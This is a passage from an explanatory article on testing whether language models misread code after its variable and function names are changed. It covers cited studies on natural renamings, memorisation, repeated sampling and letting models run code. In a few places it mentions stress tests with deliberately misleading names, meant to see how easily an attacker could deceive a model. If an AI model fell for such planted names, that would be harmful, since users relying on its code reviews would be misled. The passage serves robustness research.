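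Running a renamed program once may not reveal that the renaming broke it. The earlier loop that went wrong when `total` and `x` became one variable still returns the correct answer, 2, for [1, 3, 2], so a single test with that list would have missed the mistake. The mistake does no harm if a model is only asked what the program returns for that list, but it matters if the model has to describe, complete or review the function. Shen and colleagues also compared the syntax trees of the original and renamed programs. A syntax tree shows how the parts of a program fit together, and a proper renaming changes only the names in it.

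The changes should also suit the test's purpose. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing*, Le-Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied tools that repair bugs automatically. They interviewed four senior developers to establish what makes a code change natural, then asked ten developers to judge more than a thousand changes that preserved behaviour. The developers considered 58.8% of them natural and 19.3% unnatural. One unnatural change renamed the parameter `val1` to `b5saeqw1`.

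Natural changes accounted for only 52.4% of the cases in which the repair tools failed to give stable results. Leaving out the other changes also altered how the tools compared, and could have changed which one someone chose as the most robust. Natural changes still affected the results for 8.8% to 29.4% of the bugs, depending on the tool, so the weakness was not just a product of unnatural tests.

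Asking developers to judge every change is slow. Le-Cong and colleagues tried to automate the judgment by measuring how much a change raised the code's cross-entropy under a language model, which is the model's average surprise per token. Given one natural and one unnatural change, this measure ranked them correctly about 70% of the time. That may be accurate enough to discard the strangest changes, but not to replace the developers.

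A name that looks unnatural in one setting may be normal in another. Hooda and colleagues justify using random strings as names on the grounds that programs often contain such names after a tool has shortened or scrambled them. Shen and colleagues describe their misleading names as a stress test, not an estimate of how often such names occur in practice. Researchers should use natural changes in realistic proportions to predict errors in everyday work, and look for the most harmful names, however odd, to find out how easily an attacker could deceive a model.

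The test programs should be new to the models, which may remember published answers to familiar ones. Changing the names in old programs isn't enough, because the original versions may still be familiar. It's better to write new programs and produce all the versions from them, as Lampinen and colleagues did with new logic problems modelled on well-known experiments. Researchers can also keep a function's descriptive name and change its code. If the second line of `count_odds` adds up `1 - x % 2` instead of `x % 2`, the function returns 1 for [1, 2, 3, 5]. A model that still answers 3 has either followed the name or remembered the usual code.

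Models often give different answers when asked the same question twice, so researchers should ask each question several times. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering correctly whatever the names are. If researchers ask once with the original names and once with new ones, 16% of its answers will go from right to wrong by chance alone, and another 16% from wrong to right. Researchers can measure how much of the change is due to chance by also asking about the original program twice. Repeated runs don't make up for testing too few programs, because a hundred answers about one function are still evidence about only that function.

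A robustness test should include neutral names as well as misleading ones, to separate the effect of losing the information in names from the effect of relying on misleading ones. Each version of the code should differ from the others in only one respect, so researchers can tell what caused a drop in performance.

A report of robustness test results should state the exact model, the prompt, how much reasoning the model could do, and any tools it had. In *DERELAB*, 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning task showed a significant bias towards earlier beliefs, but turning on extended reasoning suppressed the bias in Qwen3-32B. A result from one setting may therefore not hold for the same model in another. The report should state default settings too, because companies can change them later.

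### Models that can run code

A model with access to Python can run `count_evens` to find out what it returns, without reading its second line. Whether a test should allow this depends on what researchers want to learn. They should withhold Python when testing whether a model can follow a program, because the model could otherwise run the program instead. A test of a coding agent's reliability should let the agent run code, since that is how people use it.

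Shen and colleagues note that professional programmers also use browsers, documentation and tools. The models in their 2026 experiments could use none of these, which isolates the effect of names but makes the test less realistic. The researchers leave tests with tools to future work. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a renaming test that compares the same models with and without the ability to run code, so it is still uncertain how much running code would help.

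The ability to run code should nearly eliminate errors in predicting the output of short, self-contained programs, as long as the model actually runs them. Other questions are harder, such as whether a function does what its name says, because the model has to choose an input to test. If `count_evens` actually counts odd numbers, it still returns 2 for [1, 2, 3, 4], which would seem to confirm the false name.

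Running code also tends to miss behaviour that somebody has hidden on purpose. Suppose a function called `check_password` accepts the user's password and one other secret word. A model could try a million random passwords without finding the secret word, which might be obvious to anyone who reads the code. Some code can't be run at all, such as a fragment of a decompiled program or a function that depends on a missing file.

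Running a program does not show what its programmer wanted. In the 2026 experiment by Shukla and colleagues, two AI agents could run their tests, but the one without the written requirements missed many candidate bugs that the other found.

Researchers should give a model the same questions with and without a tool for running code, and record when it runs the code and which inputs it tries. The names may influence those choices too. A model has a reason to test `count_evens` if it treats the name as unreliable, but may never run the function if it treats the name as accurate.
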